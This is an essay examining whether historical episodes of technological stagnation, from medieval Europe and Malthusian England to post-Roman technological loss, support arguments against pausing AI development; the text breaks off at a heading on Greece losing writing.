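# Centuries of technological stagnation and whether progress is the default: the historical argument in debates over pausing AI

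## What is the argument from historical stagnation, and what would count as stagnation?

The argument from historical stagnation concerns whether a society can hold a technology back, and what happens to a society that does. People who use it point to long periods when technology seems to have stood still, such as in medieval Europe, the Ottoman Empire without printing presses, and China under the Ming dynasty. In recent years they have often applied it to artificial intelligence, especially to the idea of an AI pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems, whether by one company, one state or all states. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a temporary pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Over 33,000 people had signed it by the time Human Progress, a website about long-run gains in living standards, published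 an essay against the idea. By autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, was also calling for a slower pace. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* described his call as partly good business for the companies already in front.

Few users of the argument write it out in full. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Technology advances by default.
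2. Long stops are rare.
3. The societies that stopped paid dearly for it.
4. So a pause in AI would either fail, because the technology would advance anyway, or succeed and do great harm.

Different people rely on different premises. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that governments that overregulate AI risk repeating the Ottoman refusal of the printing press (Hetzner 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). The Human Progress essay draws the same warning from Ming China. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that bans on a technology only delay it. They write for Mechanize, which has a stake in the question because it wants to automate whole jobs, and the essay ends by advertising for engineers. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* comes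 closest to the conclusion in step 4. It argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state and would delay enormous prosperity.

People who believe the reverse of premise 1 cite the same history. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, told a TED audience in April 2017 that technology "does not automatically improve". He said it gets better only when a lot of people work very hard at it, and probably gets worse if left to itself. His examples were the Egyptians, who forgot how to build pyramids, the Romans, who forgot how to build aqueducts, and the United States, which put a man on the moon in 1969 but could not send anyone into orbit by 2017 (Bronner (2017), *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk’s ‘Boring’ TED Talk*, gives the full exchange). Elmore and De Simone, who run the pro-pause group PauseAI US, similarly write that progress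 takes work, foresight and planning, and they count a pause as part of the planning.

Denying premise 1 doesn't settle whether to pause, though. If progress is rare and fragile, someone could conclude, with Elmore and De Simone, that it needs careful steering. But someone could also conclude that nobody should ever risk stopping it, because a field that has stopped may not start again. An opponent of a pause can therefore start from either "technology always advances" or "technology hardly ever advances", which is some reason to doubt how much their conclusion depends on the history.

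Step 4 also has an internal tension. If the Ottomans kept the press out for two hundred years, as Al Olama says, then a ban can work for a very long time, so the case cannot be used to show both that bans do harm and that bans fail. One can reconcile the two claims by saying that a ban works locally while the rest of the world advances, leaving the banning society behind. That position is coherent, but it is an argument against one state pausing alone and barely applies to a pause by all states.

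The argument also assumes, usually without saying so, that AI can stand in for technology as a whole. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* states this premise directly. It argues that AI that can replace human labour would come to drive nearly all economic growth, so stopping it "would be like halting technology itself", much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held up most of what came after. Elmore and De Simone call this a category error. They say it groups AI with the steam engine and the smartphone regardless of each technology's particular effects, and extrapolates only from technologies that turned out well. The economic historian Adam Tooze criticises such analogies more broadly. He writes that people begin in uncertainty, turn to history and come away with a story whose ending reassures them, and that this reassurance is part of what misleads them (Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook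 477 Against historic normalization*).

### Three senses of "default"

A default is what happens when nobody makes a special effort to cause or prevent it. Applied to technology, the word covers at least three claims, and the meaning of premise 1 tends to shift between them.

One is *steady improvement*, the claim that technique gets better year after year without special effort. This is a claim about a rate, and it is the one Musk denies. The growth of the past two centuries is poor evidence for it, because firms and governments paid more and more people to do research during that time.

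Another is *eventual arrival*: whatever is feasible and useful gets built sooner or later. Barnett and colleagues defend this claim mainly by citing multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. That is decent evidence that the invention did not depend on one person, but it doesn't show how long the world had to wait for the prerequisites. Even if each invention builds on earlier ones, a thousand idle years could separate one from the next. The claim also doesn't specify when an invention will arrive, and Barnett and colleagues grant that barriers cause delay, which is what the letter of March 2023 asked for.

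Musk's TED answer shows that a person can believe a particular technology will eventually arrive and still reject the claim that technology steadily improves. A minute before he said that technology does not improve by itself, he had called sustainable energy inevitable, because an unsustainable source must eventually run out. He said Tesla's value lay in how many years sooner it brought the change. But he called becoming a space-faring civilisation "definitely not inevitable".

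The remaining sense is a *burden of proof*, under which a technology goes ahead unless whoever would stop it makes the case for doing so. This is a rule for making decisions, so the historical record of inventions can't establish it. The Human Progress essay relies on it when criticizing overuse of the precautionary principle, which says roughly that whoever introduces something dangerous must first show that it is safe. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that if companies had to "prove" their systems safe before release, they probably couldn't do so even in decades, and a pause meant to last six months would be extended repeatedly. Elmore and De Simone put the burden on the builders. They want trusted guardrails, plans for mass job loss and broad public consent, for example through a global referendum, before anybody resumes work on superintelligent AI.

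History can bear indirectly on the dispute over who must prove what. If most past bans had been ruinous, that would be a reason to demand a stronger case from the next person who proposes one. But how strong a case to demand also depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it, and knowing when the windmill was invented doesn't help answer either question. Expecting a technology to arrive eventually doesn't settle who must prove what either, since governments license many drugs and aircraft that they fully expect to reach the market. A society that loses its techniques is a counterexample to steady improvement in that society, though the same techniques may still appear elsewhere. Neither fact settles whom a regulator should believe.

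### What counts as a stop

Premises 2 and 3 need a definition of stagnation. Broadly, stagnation is a long period with little or no lasting improvement in technique, but quite different histories fit that description.

The plainest case of stagnation would be *no invention*. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), the economic historian Gregory Clark offers Australia as an example. People arrived there 40,000 to 60,000 years ago, and technology "seemingly remained frozen" until the British came in 1788. His evidence is the state of Aboriginal technology at first contact, which is weak support for a claim about the previous fifty millennia. Pure cases of this kind are hard to establish because an absence of inventions is hard to distinguish from an absence of records.

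Stagnation can also mean *invention without effect*, where people invent things that either do not spread into ordinary use (historians call this spread diffusion) or spread without raising productivity, the output a society gets from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Clark's book, for example, lists things that medieval Europeans used and the Greeks and Romans did not: nailed horseshoes, windmills, spectacles and mechanical clocks. Yet he also treats English production technique between 1240 and 1600 as static, because output per person, for a given amount of land per person, did not rise. Both statements can be true, so a writer who says only that "technology stagnated" in medieval England has not made clear whether people stopped inventing or their inventions failed to raise productivity.

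Outside the Middle Ages, too, invention can bring little productivity growth, and productivity can grow without radical inventions. The economist Paul Krugman points out that the productivity gains from information technology came late and faded early, while the great boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies (Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*).

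A society can also undergo *technological loss*, in which techniques it once used disappear. Clark's starkest example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland for about 12,000 years. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate a good deal of fish, but they did neither when Europeans met them in the late eighteenth century. Musk's examples of the pyramids and aqueducts are also cases of loss. Loss is the most direct counterexample to steady improvement, because the society's technology gets worse.

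Whether a stop is regional or global matters as much as what kind of stop it is. In Al Olama's account, the Middle East banned the printing press while it "was adopted everywhere on Earth", so the stop was regional. Most of the famous episodes are too. Clark, for example, repeats the claim that China, with its population still growing, lost the ability to build large ocean-going ships at about the time the Portuguese were learning to sail to India. A region that stops can copy its neighbours later, but they can harm it in the meantime, and much of the harm in these stories is of that kind. If the whole world stopped, there would be no neighbour to copy or fear. Long stops may therefore be rare for the world as a whole but not for individual regions, and the harm from a regional stop is a doubtful guide to the harm from a global one.

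### The Malthusian economy

Nobody in 1300 measured technology, so economic historians infer it from surviving evidence about wages, rents and, very roughly, population. They use a model that descends from Thomas Robert Malthus's 1798 essay on population. In a Malthusian economy, better technology eventually supports more people and does not make each person richer for long.

The simplest version appears in Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of England from 1250 to 1870. A society produces output Y from land and labour:

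Y = A · Z^α · L^(1−α)

Here A is productivity, Z is land, L is population (standing in for the number of workers) and α is the share of land in output. Clark finds that land rents took about 24 percent of English income from 1200 to 1800, so α of about a quarter is a reasonable figure to keep in mind. If employers compete for workers and pay each one what the last worker hired adds to output, the real wage w is

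w = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

or, leaving out the constant, w is proportional to A(Z/L)^α. Better technique raises the wage. More people on the same land lower it, because each extra family has to farm worse soil or squeeze a little more out of the same field. Bouscasse and colleagues call the assumption about pay a strong one for pre-industrial England, and it is, but the model needs something of the kind to connect wages to productivity.

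Now let Z stay constant. In growth rates, the formula becomes

growth of w = growth of A − α × growth of L

and if the wage does not change over the period, then A grows at α times the growth rate of population. With α at a quarter, a population that grows by 0.4 percent a year at a constant wage implies productivity growth of 0.1 percent a year.

Invention can leave wages flat because the population grows in response. If a better plough raises A by 10 percent, wages rise by 10 percent at once. Better-fed families lose fewer children, so births exceed deaths and the population grows. Land per person then shrinks and wages fall. With α at a quarter, wages are back where they started when the population has grown by 46 percent (1.1 to the fourth power is about 1.46), and total output is also 46 percent higher. Families are then as poor as their great-grandparents were, even though the plough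 spread and raised productivity, and an observer with only wage records would see no sign of the improvement.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the Malthusian model across pre-industrial societies. Places with better technology and more productive land had denser populations, as the model predicts, but they were not significantly richer per person. The blogger Jason Collins concludes that a period of stagnant incomes may still have been very dynamic (Collins, in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*). He also cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that world population grew faster as it got larger. More people had more ideas, so technology advanced faster while income per person hardly changed (Collins, in *World economic history in two diagrams*).

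England is the clearest example of the formula with A held constant. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues, including the Black Death, cut the population in half, and real wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that English productivity growth was zero before 1600 and about 2 percent a decade for the next two centuries. High wages therefore don't prove that there was invention, since fifteenth-century wages were high because of the plague.

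Clark applies the same reasoning to the whole world. He puts world population at 300 million in the year 1 and 310 million in the year 1000. With α at a quarter, that implies an improvement in technique of less than 1 percent over the millennium. By this measure, technical progress can nearly stop worldwide. But the population figures are uncertain. Clark notes that estimates for Italy alone in 14 AD range from 7 to 17 million, a gap as large as the supposed growth of the whole world in a thousand years. A low figure for A is also compatible with plenty of invention.

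Clark takes the model further than most, claiming that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BC. In a critical review, Persson thought readers might ask how literally to take him. One can use the formula without fully accepting Clark's claim, but it has limits that matter for the cases that follow.

Productivity growth can be inferred from population growth alone only over long spans. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so half of a plague's effect on the population remained more than a century later. Modest productivity growth could therefore keep wages well above their usual level for several centuries before they fell back. Historians call such periods golden ages or, in Jack Goldstone's word, efflorescences. Wages change during these periods, so an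 estimate of productivity growth based on population growth must also add in wage growth. After about 1760, population growth also lowered wages less, as steam power made land less important to production and α fell. This change and the later decline in birth rates help explain how sustained growth, in which income per person rises for generations, became possible.

A is also broader than technology, because it includes anything that raises output for given land and labour, even a legal reform. Bouscasse and colleagues note that Henry VIII's sale of monastic land would show up in their productivity series. A also weights each improvement by how much people spend on the product, so a large improvement in a minor product barely changes A. If books take one thousandth of all spending and printing makes their production ten times as efficient, A rises by about a quarter of one percent while the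 share stays that small. That is too little to detect in any medieval estimate. Printing's effects on science, law or religion would enter A only later, and only so far as they raised output elsewhere.

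## Did technology stand still in medieval Europe?

The idea that the Middle Ages were stagnant began as a complaint about literature. In the fourteenth century, the Italian poet Petrarch called the centuries since Rome's decline a time of darkness, mainly because people wrote poor Latin and had forgotten what Rome achieved. Enlightenment writers such as Voltaire and Edward Gibbon also saw the period as dark and put much of the blame on the Church. None of these writers had studied medieval technology such as ploughs or mills. In a letter addressed to posterity, Petrarch mentions needing spectacles after he turned sixty, which Italian craftsmen had invented about twenty years before he was born.

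Twentieth-century historians who studied ploughs and mills largely rejected the idea that medieval technology stood still. The best known is the American historian Lynn White Jr., whose *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) has chapters on the stirrup, on ploughs, harness and field rotation, and on machines. According to *Determined disjunction* (2019), the book largely created the study of medieval technology as a discipline. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that early medieval Europe overcame technical barriers that had held back the Romans. Gans (2012), in *The Medieval Horse Harness*, writes that nobody can now discuss western Europe's economic development after the year 1000 without discussing its technology.

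White's boldest claim has fared worst. He argued that the stirrup made it possible to charge on horseback with a lance, and that feudal society grew up to pay for the horsemen. Bernard Bachrach replied that the armies of Charles Martel, the eighth-century Frankish ruler in White's story, hardly used stirrups. Course material from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) describes this attack as especially destructive. The dispute lasted about thirty years, according to KPU's *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, and much of it concerned whether White had used one device to explain a whole social order. A Gresham College lecture on medieval farming notes that historians have made the same complaint about his "agricultural revolution" for decades. But Whitney (2019), in *Lynn White's "Roots" and Medieval Technology and Social Change*, finds that later scholars mostly toned down his claims about how fast and universal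 the changes were, and kept his main observation that medieval technology was changing.

### What changed, and when

"Medieval Europe" covers about a thousand years, and the word "dark" suits the early part better. In the centuries after 500, towns shrank across much of the old western empire and some Roman techniques disappeared (see the next section). People were still adopting new techniques in those centuries, but most of the expansion came later. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that the number of European cities more than tripled between 800 and 1300, as did their total population. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *Medieval cities through the lens of urban economics*, describe medieval Europe as urbanizing dramatically, especially compared with the Middle East.

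Farming mattered most, because most people farmed. The old two-field rotation left half of a village's arable land fallow each year, while the three-field rotation, which Frankish estates were using by the late eighth century, left only a third. A village with 600 acres could therefore sow 400 instead of 300. The extra spring crop could be oats for horses, or peas and beans for people. The gain in food was probably less than a third, since land that rests less often tends to yield less per acre. Many English villages kept to two fields for centuries.

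The rigid padded horse collar, in use in Europe by about the ninth century, put the load on the animal's shoulders. Older accounts claimed that ancient harness half-strangled horses and wasted most of their strength. Later trials with reconstructed harness suggested a much smaller difference, and Gans asks in a subtitle whether the change was a revolution or an evolution. Horses work faster than oxen but need oats. Oxen still did most of the ploughing on English lords' estates in 1300.

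The Romans already had watermills, but medieval Europeans built far more of them. Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, lists about 6,000 mills in 1086 (historians' counts start at about 5,600). England then had perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people, so there was a mill for every 250 to 350 people. Each mill spared households, mostly the women in them, hours of grinding grain by hand. The count doesn't show when the mills were built, but it is evidence that the technology had spread, which the first mention of an invention is not. Millwrights later adapted waterwheels to pound cloth, hammer iron and drive bellows.

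Windmills came later, and the first secure records of them in England and northern France date from the late twelfth century. The whole body of the mill turned on a post to face the wind, and it could supply mechanical power in flat country without fast streams. Blast furnaces appeared in Sweden sometime between the mid-twelfth and mid-fourteenth centuries. They were hot enough to melt iron, so they could run for weeks and the iron could be poured into moulds. England's first blast furnace dates from the 1490s.

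Mechanical clocks driven by falling weights date from the late thirteenth century, and many towns put up public ones in the fourteenth. They gave people hours of equal length and craftsmen practice in precise gearing. Spectacles appeared in Italy in the 1280s and let ageing scribes and craftsmen keep doing close work. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, and William Caxton brought the press to England in 1476.

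Few of these devices appeared first in Europe. Chinese ironworkers had run blast furnaces for more than a thousand years before Europeans did, Persia had windmills by the tenth century, and printers in China and Korea used movable type before Gutenberg. Europeans copied some of these devices and probably reinvented others, and for several nobody knows which. Either way, there is a good deal of evidence, especially after 1000, that medieval Europeans kept adopting new technology.

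### What the heavy plough did

A list of devices doesn't show that any of them made much difference, but economists have tried to measure the effect of at least one, the heavy plough.

Farmers had used the ard, or scratch plough, since antiquity. It tore up the surface of light soil and worked well enough around the Mediterranean, but it did badly on wet clay. The heavy plough had a coulter that cut the earth vertically, an asymmetrical share that cut it horizontally, and a mouldboard that turned the cut strip over. Turning the soil killed weeds and brought up nutrients. It also piled the earth into long ridges, with furrows between them that drained the field. This helped on wet clay, but on light sandy soil a heavy plough could gradually ruin the land. White argued that the plough opened northern Europe's clay soils to farming and so fed more people and more towns.

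The historian Rodney Hilton, reviewing White in 1963, suggested that population growth might have come first, leading crowded farmers to take up a plough that could work harder ground. A correlation between ploughs and towns would fit either explanation. Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2016), in *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe*, therefore looked at soil. Clay formed thousands of years before anyone ploughed it, so medieval population growth cannot have put it there. If White was right, places with plenty of fertile clay should have started to grow faster than other places only after the plough spread. They compared Danish counties and then European regions, and in both, places with more fertile clay urbanized more after about 1000.

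*The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe*, a 2013 working paper by Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard, sets out the European test in detail. Dating the plough was difficult. White thought the Slavs had it by the late sixth century, and lopsided ploughshares from south-eastern Europe date from between the seventh and tenth centuries. But farmers also fitted coulters, and perhaps asymmetrical shares, to ards, so these parts alone don't establish that a plough was heavy. High ridges are better evidence because they take a mouldboard to make, and the earliest ones archaeologists have dated are from around 1000. Andersen and colleagues used that date, then repeated the analysis without assuming one. In the second version, clay regions became more densely populated from about 900, and cities followed a century or two later.

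The test covered nearly 270 regions from 500 to 1300. It compared each region with its own past, which removes the effect of the region's permanent features, and it removed changes that all of Europe shared in a given century. It also controlled for temperature, universities, land suited to rye, a Roman past and access to the sea. As a check, Andersen and colleagues repeated the test with land suited to potatoes, which no European grew before Columbus. As expected, that land had no advantage in the medieval centuries.

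Researchers estimated the plough's effect by subtracting its estimated contribution from each region. Europe had about 2.05 cities per 10,000 square kilometres in 900 and 3.21 in 1300. They estimate that it would have had 3.05 in 1300 without the plough. On this estimate, the plough accounts for 14.3 percent of the increase in cities and, by a similar calculation, 7.7 percent of the increase in population density.

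The estimates changed as the work went on. In *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe*, a summary of a later working paper, Skovsgaard (2015) credits the plough with more than 40 percent of the new towns in Denmark between 1000 and 1300 and more than 15 percent of the new cities in Europe. *The Heavy Plough and the Foundation of New Medieval Towns AD 1000*, on medieval.eu, reports the same Danish figure for the published article. The Danish and European figures shouldn't be averaged, because they describe different places and use different data.

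The European population figures are the weakest part of the evidence. Nobody took a census in 1100, so the compilers of the data spread rough national totals over regions using fixed geographical weights. When Andersen and colleagues allowed for similarities between neighbouring regions, the population result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the result for cities held up. The city count, however, registers only new cities and misses the growth of old ones. Still, Hilton's objection now has a decent answer. White's revolution looks more like one substantial cause among many, with other causes accounting for most of Europe's urban growth.

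### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth in England was zero from 1250 until 1600, which seems at first to contradict all of this. Their method builds on the wage formula from the previous section.

If technique never changes, a graph with population along the bottom and the real wage up the side will show every decade on a single downward-sloping line, which economists call a labour demand curve. Plague moves the country up and to the left along the line, to fewer people and better pay. Recovery moves it back down. Better technique shifts the whole line outward, so that the same number of people earn more. The task is to distinguish such shifts from movement along the line.

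Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death to estimate the slope of the relationship between population and wages. The plague arrived in 1348 and killed people for reasons unrelated to English wages, so the change in wages from just before to just after it shows how wages respond to population. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law tried to hold wages at their old level and may have partly succeeded for a few years. They estimated a slope of 0.70, meaning that a 1 percent smaller population led to wages about 0.7 percent higher.

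If the population grows by 10 percent over some decades, the slope implies that wages should fall by about 7 percent. If they fall by only 5 percent, the 2 percent difference counts as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues did this calculation decade by decade, using the pay of unskilled building workers and population estimates, which rest largely on manorial records for the years before 1540. They filtered out short-lived changes, such as those from bad harvests, and let the average productivity growth rate change once between 1550 and 1800 and again in 1810. The most likely date for the earlier change was 1600, but this is far from certain, since the simplest version of their model gives a 27 percent chance that it came in 1680 or later.

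Land's share of income, about a quarter in Clark's figures, would imply a much shallower slope than 0.70. Part of the gap may arise because extra workers are a poor substitute for extra land, but the adjustment that Bouscasse and colleagues try lowers the implied land share only to 0.46. The choice of slope barely affects the medieval result, however, because by 1630 England was back at almost the same point on the graph as in 1300.

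The later growth rates do depend on the model, and Bouscasse and colleagues give three versions. The figures are percent per decade.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, land less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Adding capital lowers the rates because tools and buildings then account for some of the extra output. The large drop in the last row comes from coal, which replaced food, fodder and firewood as the main source of energy and so made land less important. Less productivity growth is then needed to explain why pay rose while the population grew fast. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer this last version.

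Productivity growth of 2 percent a decade is about 0.2 percent a year, a pace at which productivity doubles in 350 years. From 1600 to 1800 it compounds to a gain of 49 percent. Growth of 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860 adds another 28 percent, leaving productivity about 90 percent higher in 1860 than in 1600. Because the rates are rounded, this is close to but doesn't exactly match the direct estimate of Bouscasse and colleagues, a rise of 95 percent between 1500 and 1850.

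The estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 also has a margin of error, about 1 percent a decade either way in the preferred version. World population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which Bouscasse and colleagues say is well within their range. Growth at that rate would total 15 percent over 35 decades. The estimate is therefore compatible with very slow improvement, but hardly with any that a person would have noticed in a lifetime. English farmers and craftsmen were under no order to stop improving their methods, so the result counts against the idea that productivity rises steadily when people are left alone.

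Medieval wages may not have been market wages, but this would not affect the result if lords always underpaid by the same proportion, because only changes in wages matter. If underpayment shrank as serfdom declined, the method would count the effect of freer labour as better technique and overstate productivity growth, which strengthens the finding of zero growth. Using the wages of farm labourers or craftsmen, or other population figures, also changes the results little.

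### Income per person before 1800

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues reached a more optimistic view in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They estimated income per person by adding up the output of farms, workshops and services and dividing by the population. Bouscasse and colleagues describe the resulting series as slow but steady growth from the start, but growth looks uneven when measured a century at a time. In 1990 dollars, English income per person rose from roughly $750 in 1300 to $1,100 in 1400. It was still about $1,100 in 1600, then passed $1,500 by 1700.

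The plague can explain the first rise in income, but it is odd that income stayed high after daily wages had fallen back. In the early seventeenth century, income per person in the Broadberry series was still nearly 50% higher than in 1300.

Perhaps people were working more days. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated that the working year shortened sharply after the Black Death, returned to its old length by the early seventeenth century and then kept growing. That helps explain why incomes rose faster than daily wages after 1650. It doesn't explain the gap between incomes and wages from 1300 to 1600, because they estimate that the working year was about as long at the end of that period as at the start. Income per person also includes rents and profits, which could have grown while wages did not. One of the series could also be wrong.

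Clark thinks Broadberry's estimates of medieval English incomes are too low. He argues from poll-tax lists of around 1381 that too many people worked outside farming for England to have been so poor. But his own series puts English productivity in the mid-nineteenth century no higher than in the fifteenth, whereas Robert Allen estimates that productivity in agriculture alone rose 162 percent between 1500 and 1850. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the difference between Clark's results and theirs to an error in his 2010 series, which created a false drop of about 22 percent around 1550. Clark himself had said that the ups and downs in his series, if real, were inexplicable.

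Researchers also dispute the population figures. Broadberry and colleagues estimate a substantially smaller English population before the Black Death than Clark does. When Bouscasse and colleagues reran their model with the lower figures, the estimated path of productivity hardly changed. Other researchers who used Broadberry's output data found that output per worker began to rise around 1600 in farming, industry and services. Even the more optimistic series therefore gives some support to a late start for lasting growth, and researchers now disagree mostly about how poor England was before the plague.

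### How invention and flat productivity fit together

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two sources cover mostly different periods. The English productivity series starts in 1250 and the plough study ends in 1300, so they overlap by only 50 years. By 1250, farmers had been using the heavy plough for two centuries or more, and horse collars, watermills and three-field rotation were already old.

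Population growth gives a rough estimate of how much productivity could have risen before the series begins. England's population grew from perhaps two million in 1086 to five million on the eve of the plague. For wages to have stayed level during that growth, productivity must have risen by about 26 percent if land has a weight of a quarter, or by about 64 percent with the weight of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues prefer. Those figures are probably too high, because wages fell between 1250 and 1300 and some of the extra food came from clearing forest and draining marsh, which the formula counts as productivity although it may have needed only labour. Even so, productivity could have grown without making families richer.

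Several major inventions after 1250 affected only a small part of what people bought, so spectacles and town clocks, like printing, barely show up in productivity figures. Measures based on real wages also handle new products poorly. Economists calculate real wages by dividing wages by the price of a basket of goods, and spectacles had no price in 1250. A scribe who could work another fifteen years with spectacles was far better off, but the index includes almost none of that gain.

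The slow spread of inventions also matters. Blast furnaces reached England perhaps two centuries after Swedish ironworkers had them, and even the printing press had little more than a century to have an effect before 1600.

Productivity rises when people farm better, but it also falls when the weather worsens, soil wears out or war cuts off trade. The warm centuries that had favoured northern farming ended at about the time the English series begins, so some improvements in technique may only have kept productivity from falling. Nobody has measured this well enough to say how much it explains.

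A flat English series also cannot rule out growth in Italian or Flemish towns during the same centuries. The plough study covers far more of the continent, but it measures development by towns and population, so it cannot show whether anyone became richer.

Some medieval inventions may have raised growth only much later. Bouscasse and colleagues list movable type, and the literacy that came with it, among the plausible causes of growth after 1600. Book prices fell enormously after 1450, English literacy rose through the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and the economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities exposed to printing grew substantially faster than similar cities without it. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right about printing, a craftsman in Mainz contributed to England's growth with an invention made about 150 years before that growth appears in the figures.

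## How do societies lose technology they once had?

Between about 400 and 700, people in the western Roman Empire and the kingdoms that replaced it stopped using several techniques their ancestors had used every day. The best-known account is *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), by the archaeologist and historian Bryan Ward-Perkins. His evidence comes mostly from cheap goods, because palaces and churches reveal little about what ordinary people owned.

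Ward-Perkins's main evidence is pottery. Pots break often, but the pieces last, so archaeologists can count them and trace where they were made. Roman workshops made good pots on fast wheels in enormous numbers, and merchants carried them hundreds of miles to customers who included small farmers. Monte Testaccio, a hill in Rome, consists of the remains of roughly fifty million jars that had held imported olive oil. In Britain the large potteries closed in the early fifth century, and for at least two centuries most potters there worked without a wheel. Ward-Perkins argues that the British economy had become simpler than it was before the Romans came.

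Roof tiles also became rare. In Roman Italy, even modest farm buildings had them. By the seventh century, Italian builders used new tiles on little besides churches, and most households had roofs of thatch or wood, which burn and rot.

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that set even under water. They used concrete for the 43-metre-wide dome of the Pantheon in Rome, and nobody in Europe built another dome that wide until the fifteenth century. Yet the recipe survived, because the architect Vitruvius had described the ash mortar in the first century BC and monks copied his book throughout the Middle Ages. But a builder also needed the right ash, a crew who had done the work before and a client who wanted a vault and could pay for it.

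Aqueducts are a weaker example of forgotten technology than Musk suggested in his TED answer. The Goths cut Rome's aqueducts when they besieged the city in 537, and popes repaired several of them in the eighth century, so somebody still understood how they worked. By then Rome's population had fallen from perhaps a million to some tens of thousands, who didn't need a system of that size and couldn't have paid for it. The pyramids, which Musk also cited, are an even weaker example, because Egyptian builders went on raising huge stone temples after their kings switched to hidden tombs cut into rock. A society that stops using a technique can still lose it, because after a few generations nobody alive has run such a project.

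Ward-Perkins blames much of the damage on specialisation. A Roman farmer could buy a good pot cheaply because a workshop far away made thousands of them. Such workshops depended on safe roads, coins and distant customers, which all depended partly on a state that collected taxes in one province and paid soldiers in another. When invasions and civil wars broke up the western state, the workshops lost their customers and closed. Families who had bought their pots for generations then had no skilled potter nearby.

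### Lead in the Greenland ice

Pottery is hard to count across a continent, so researchers also use lead pollution as a rough measure of ancient industry. The Romans got much of their silver from lead ores. Smelting these ores released lead into the air, and some of it fell with the snow in Greenland, which built up in layers that scientists can date.

Joseph McConnell and colleagues published the most detailed record of lead emissions in 2018. They measured lead in an ice core at intervals of less than a year, from 1100 BC to AD 800, and used a model of the winds to estimate Europe's emissions. These peaked in the first two centuries of the Roman Empire, fell sharply with the Antonine plague, which began in about 165, and stayed low for more than 500 years.

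The drop in lead came almost 250 years before Roman rule ended in Britain, which makes lead hard to use as a measure of Rome's fall. Many provinces were still making plenty of pots and tiles in the fourth century. Lead in the ice mainly reflects silver production, which could fall because miners died, the best ore ran out or emperors put less silver in their coins.

Peat bogs preserve lead too. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* uses an index that fell from about 63 to about 42 in the early Middle Ages (500 to 1000), its lowest value since the Late Neolithic. It then rose to about 91 in the High Middle Ages and 130 in the late Middle Ages. Records from Iberia, the North Atlantic and Greenland also drop sharply between the fifth and seventh centuries. Researchers usually attribute the drop to some mixture of the Justinianic plague, a colder climate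 and the weakening of the western state, but disagree about how much each mattered.

Lead has other limits as a measure. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* points out, for much earlier periods, that copper smelting may have caused little lead pollution, that people sometimes recycled old metal instead of smelting ore, and that whole regions have no records. Recycling could matter a good deal after Rome fell, when scrap was plentiful. Because lead pollution measures output, a fall in it is decent evidence that people smelted less, but not that they had forgotten how to smelt.

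### The eastern empire and the case for continuity

The eastern half of the empire lost much less, and later. In the 530s it built the church of Hagia Sophia in Constantinople in under six years. Ward-Perkins finds that the lands around the Aegean prospered until about 600, and that Syria and Palestine still had busy potteries and markets in the eighth century, after the Arab conquest.

Constantinople is a useful comparison with Rome. The Avars, a people from the steppe, cut its main aqueduct during a siege in 626, and it stayed broken for about 140 years. In the 760s the emperor Constantine V brought in several thousand workers from across his territory and restored it. His state could still raise taxes and move labour, which probably mattered more than any engineering secret.

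Some historians think "fall" is the wrong word even for the West. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) treats these centuries as a time of religious and cultural invention, and Walter Goffart argued that many barbarian groups settled under negotiated arrangements with Roman authorities. This doesn't really answer Ward-Perkins, since a period can produce both remarkable theology and poor pottery. Chris Wickham's *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) comes closer. He accepts that large-scale production shrank, but links this to poorer landowners and thinks many peasants paid less in rent and tax as a result. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten found from skeletal measurements that Europeans were taller in the fifth and sixth centuries than under the empire. People may therefore have eaten better, as the Malthusian formula would predict where population had fallen, even though their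 roofs were worse.

### How Greece lost writing

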